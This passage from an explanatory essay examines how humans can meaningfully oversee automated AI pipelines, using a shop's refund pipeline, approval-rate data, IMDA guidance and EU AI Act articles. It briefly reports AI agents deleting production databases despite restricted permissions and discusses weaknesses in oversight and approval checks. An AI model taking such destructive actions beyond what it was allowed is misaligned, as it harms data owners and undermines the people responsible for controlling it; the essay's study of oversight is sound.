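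The pipeline failed the first condition when it applied the sixty-day rule, because it wasn't responding to the shop's current policy. A clerk who could stop the pipeline wouldn't have changed that unless she noticed the error. The pipeline could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual refunds if it reliably followed the current policy and someone understood the pipeline well enough to answer for it.

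### How people handle approval requests

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

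A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 1% of the refunds that reach a clerk are wrong, a clerk who never made a mistake would still approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a clerk who approved them all without reading. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly overseers respond as well as how often they override the agent. Response times are probably more informative here, since nobody can check a refund against the policy in two seconds.

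The shop could learn more by planting wrong refunds among the requests the clerk reviews and blocking payment on them. If she caught 12 out of 20, the true share she catches could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Still, such a test would provide the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to have before they rely on an overseer.

Large companies seem to want both faster approval and better control. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval, and 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it. Most (87%) wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and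 control. These are managers' impressions, so they are weak evidence of what staff do. Faster approval and better control are compatible if companies require fewer approvals and take more care over each.

The form of an approval request can also affect the decision. IMDA suggests that people could be required to justify approving or rejecting a high-risk action in writing. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. The shop should therefore require a reason for both approvals and rejections, so that approving isn't easier than rejecting.

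Sterz and colleagues also describe evidence that seeing a system's answer first can bias a person's judgment. Each day, the clerk could decide 20 refunds before seeing the pipeline's decisions, which would take 40 minutes at two minutes each. This would also give her some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

### Whether an overseer has to understand the mechanism

Opinions differ on how much understanding this requires. One view is that an overseer must understand how the pipeline's parts work together to produce a decision. Another is that tested behaviour, narrow permissions and reversible actions are enough. It might also be acceptable to divide the understanding among a team. Each view requires something different of the four tests.

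| View | List the contents | Reconstruct a run | Explain it | Predict the effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer must understand the mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests, limits and reversibility are enough | Only permissions, data and backups | Enough to undo the damage | No | Only for cases like those tested |
| A team can share the understanding | Someone must | Someone must | Someone must | Someone must, often by combining what several people know |

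Overseers are most valuable when something happens that nobody tested, which is also when knowing how the system works helps most. Pinto's team rejected wrong diagnoses of database faults because someone knew how databases work. The shop's operator wouldn't have deleted the file containing the sixty-day rule if she had known that the drafter took its rule on gifts from the same file.

But few overseers could meet this standard. Anthropic, which builds both Claude and Claude Code, still took weeks to explain why Claude Code had got worse. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, lost his database to a Terraform command. If the law allowed only people who could pass all four tests to oversee a pipeline, companies would have to give up many useful pipelines or, more likely, would get people to sign forms claiming an understanding they didn't have. The standard makes more sense for people who edit the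 pipeline, because they rely on predicting what their changes will do.

Supporters of limits can point out that people ride in lifts every day without knowing how they work. Engineers have tested the lifts, and the brakes hold if a cable fails. The refund pipeline's £200 cap likewise holds whatever the drafter writes. In the three database incidents, layers that the agents couldn't reach saved the data. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD also limits agents that come with other firms' software, confining them by default to the vendor's own platform.

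Someone still has to understand the limits. Crane thought his access token had a narrow purpose, but it could delete his production database. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, restricted permissions prevented none of the losses of original records on PostgreSQL. The £200 cap limits each payment but not the total, so the shop could still lose up to £400,000 a day on 2,000 refunds.

A mistake can also be reversed only if somebody notices it. A customer who doesn't get a refund will probably complain, but a job applicant may never learn that a pipeline misread her CV, so nobody will reverse the decision. Limits and reversible actions may therefore be enough for refunds, but they are a poor substitute for understanding in many of the fields where Article 14 will apply.

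Organisations already spread understanding across teams for most complicated work. IMDA describes PwC Singapore doing this for agents that draft reports. One person is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the builders watch for changes in the models, and subject specialists check each draft. At the shop, the clerk would need to know the refund policy and the pipeline's main weaknesses, and the builder how the parts connect. Article 26 allows this, since a deployer may assign oversight to several people and organise its own resources.

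A team can hold all the necessary knowledge and still fail to combine it, as Anthropic and Irregular did when neither realised that their tests were online. The team's knowledge also has to reach the overseer in time. If a clerk had to decide on the kettle refund on Friday night, a builder who could explain it on Monday would be no help unless the clerk could hold the payment until then. If everyone understood only their own part, the pipeline would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, because nobody would understand what it could do as a whole.

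Sharing oversight among several people is still the most realistic way to oversee high-risk pipelines, provided that one person is responsible for the whole pipeline and the team regularly tests its understanding. For example, before each change, the clerk, the builder and whoever writes the refund policy could separately predict how it would affect past cases, then rerun those cases with the change and discuss any wrong predictions.
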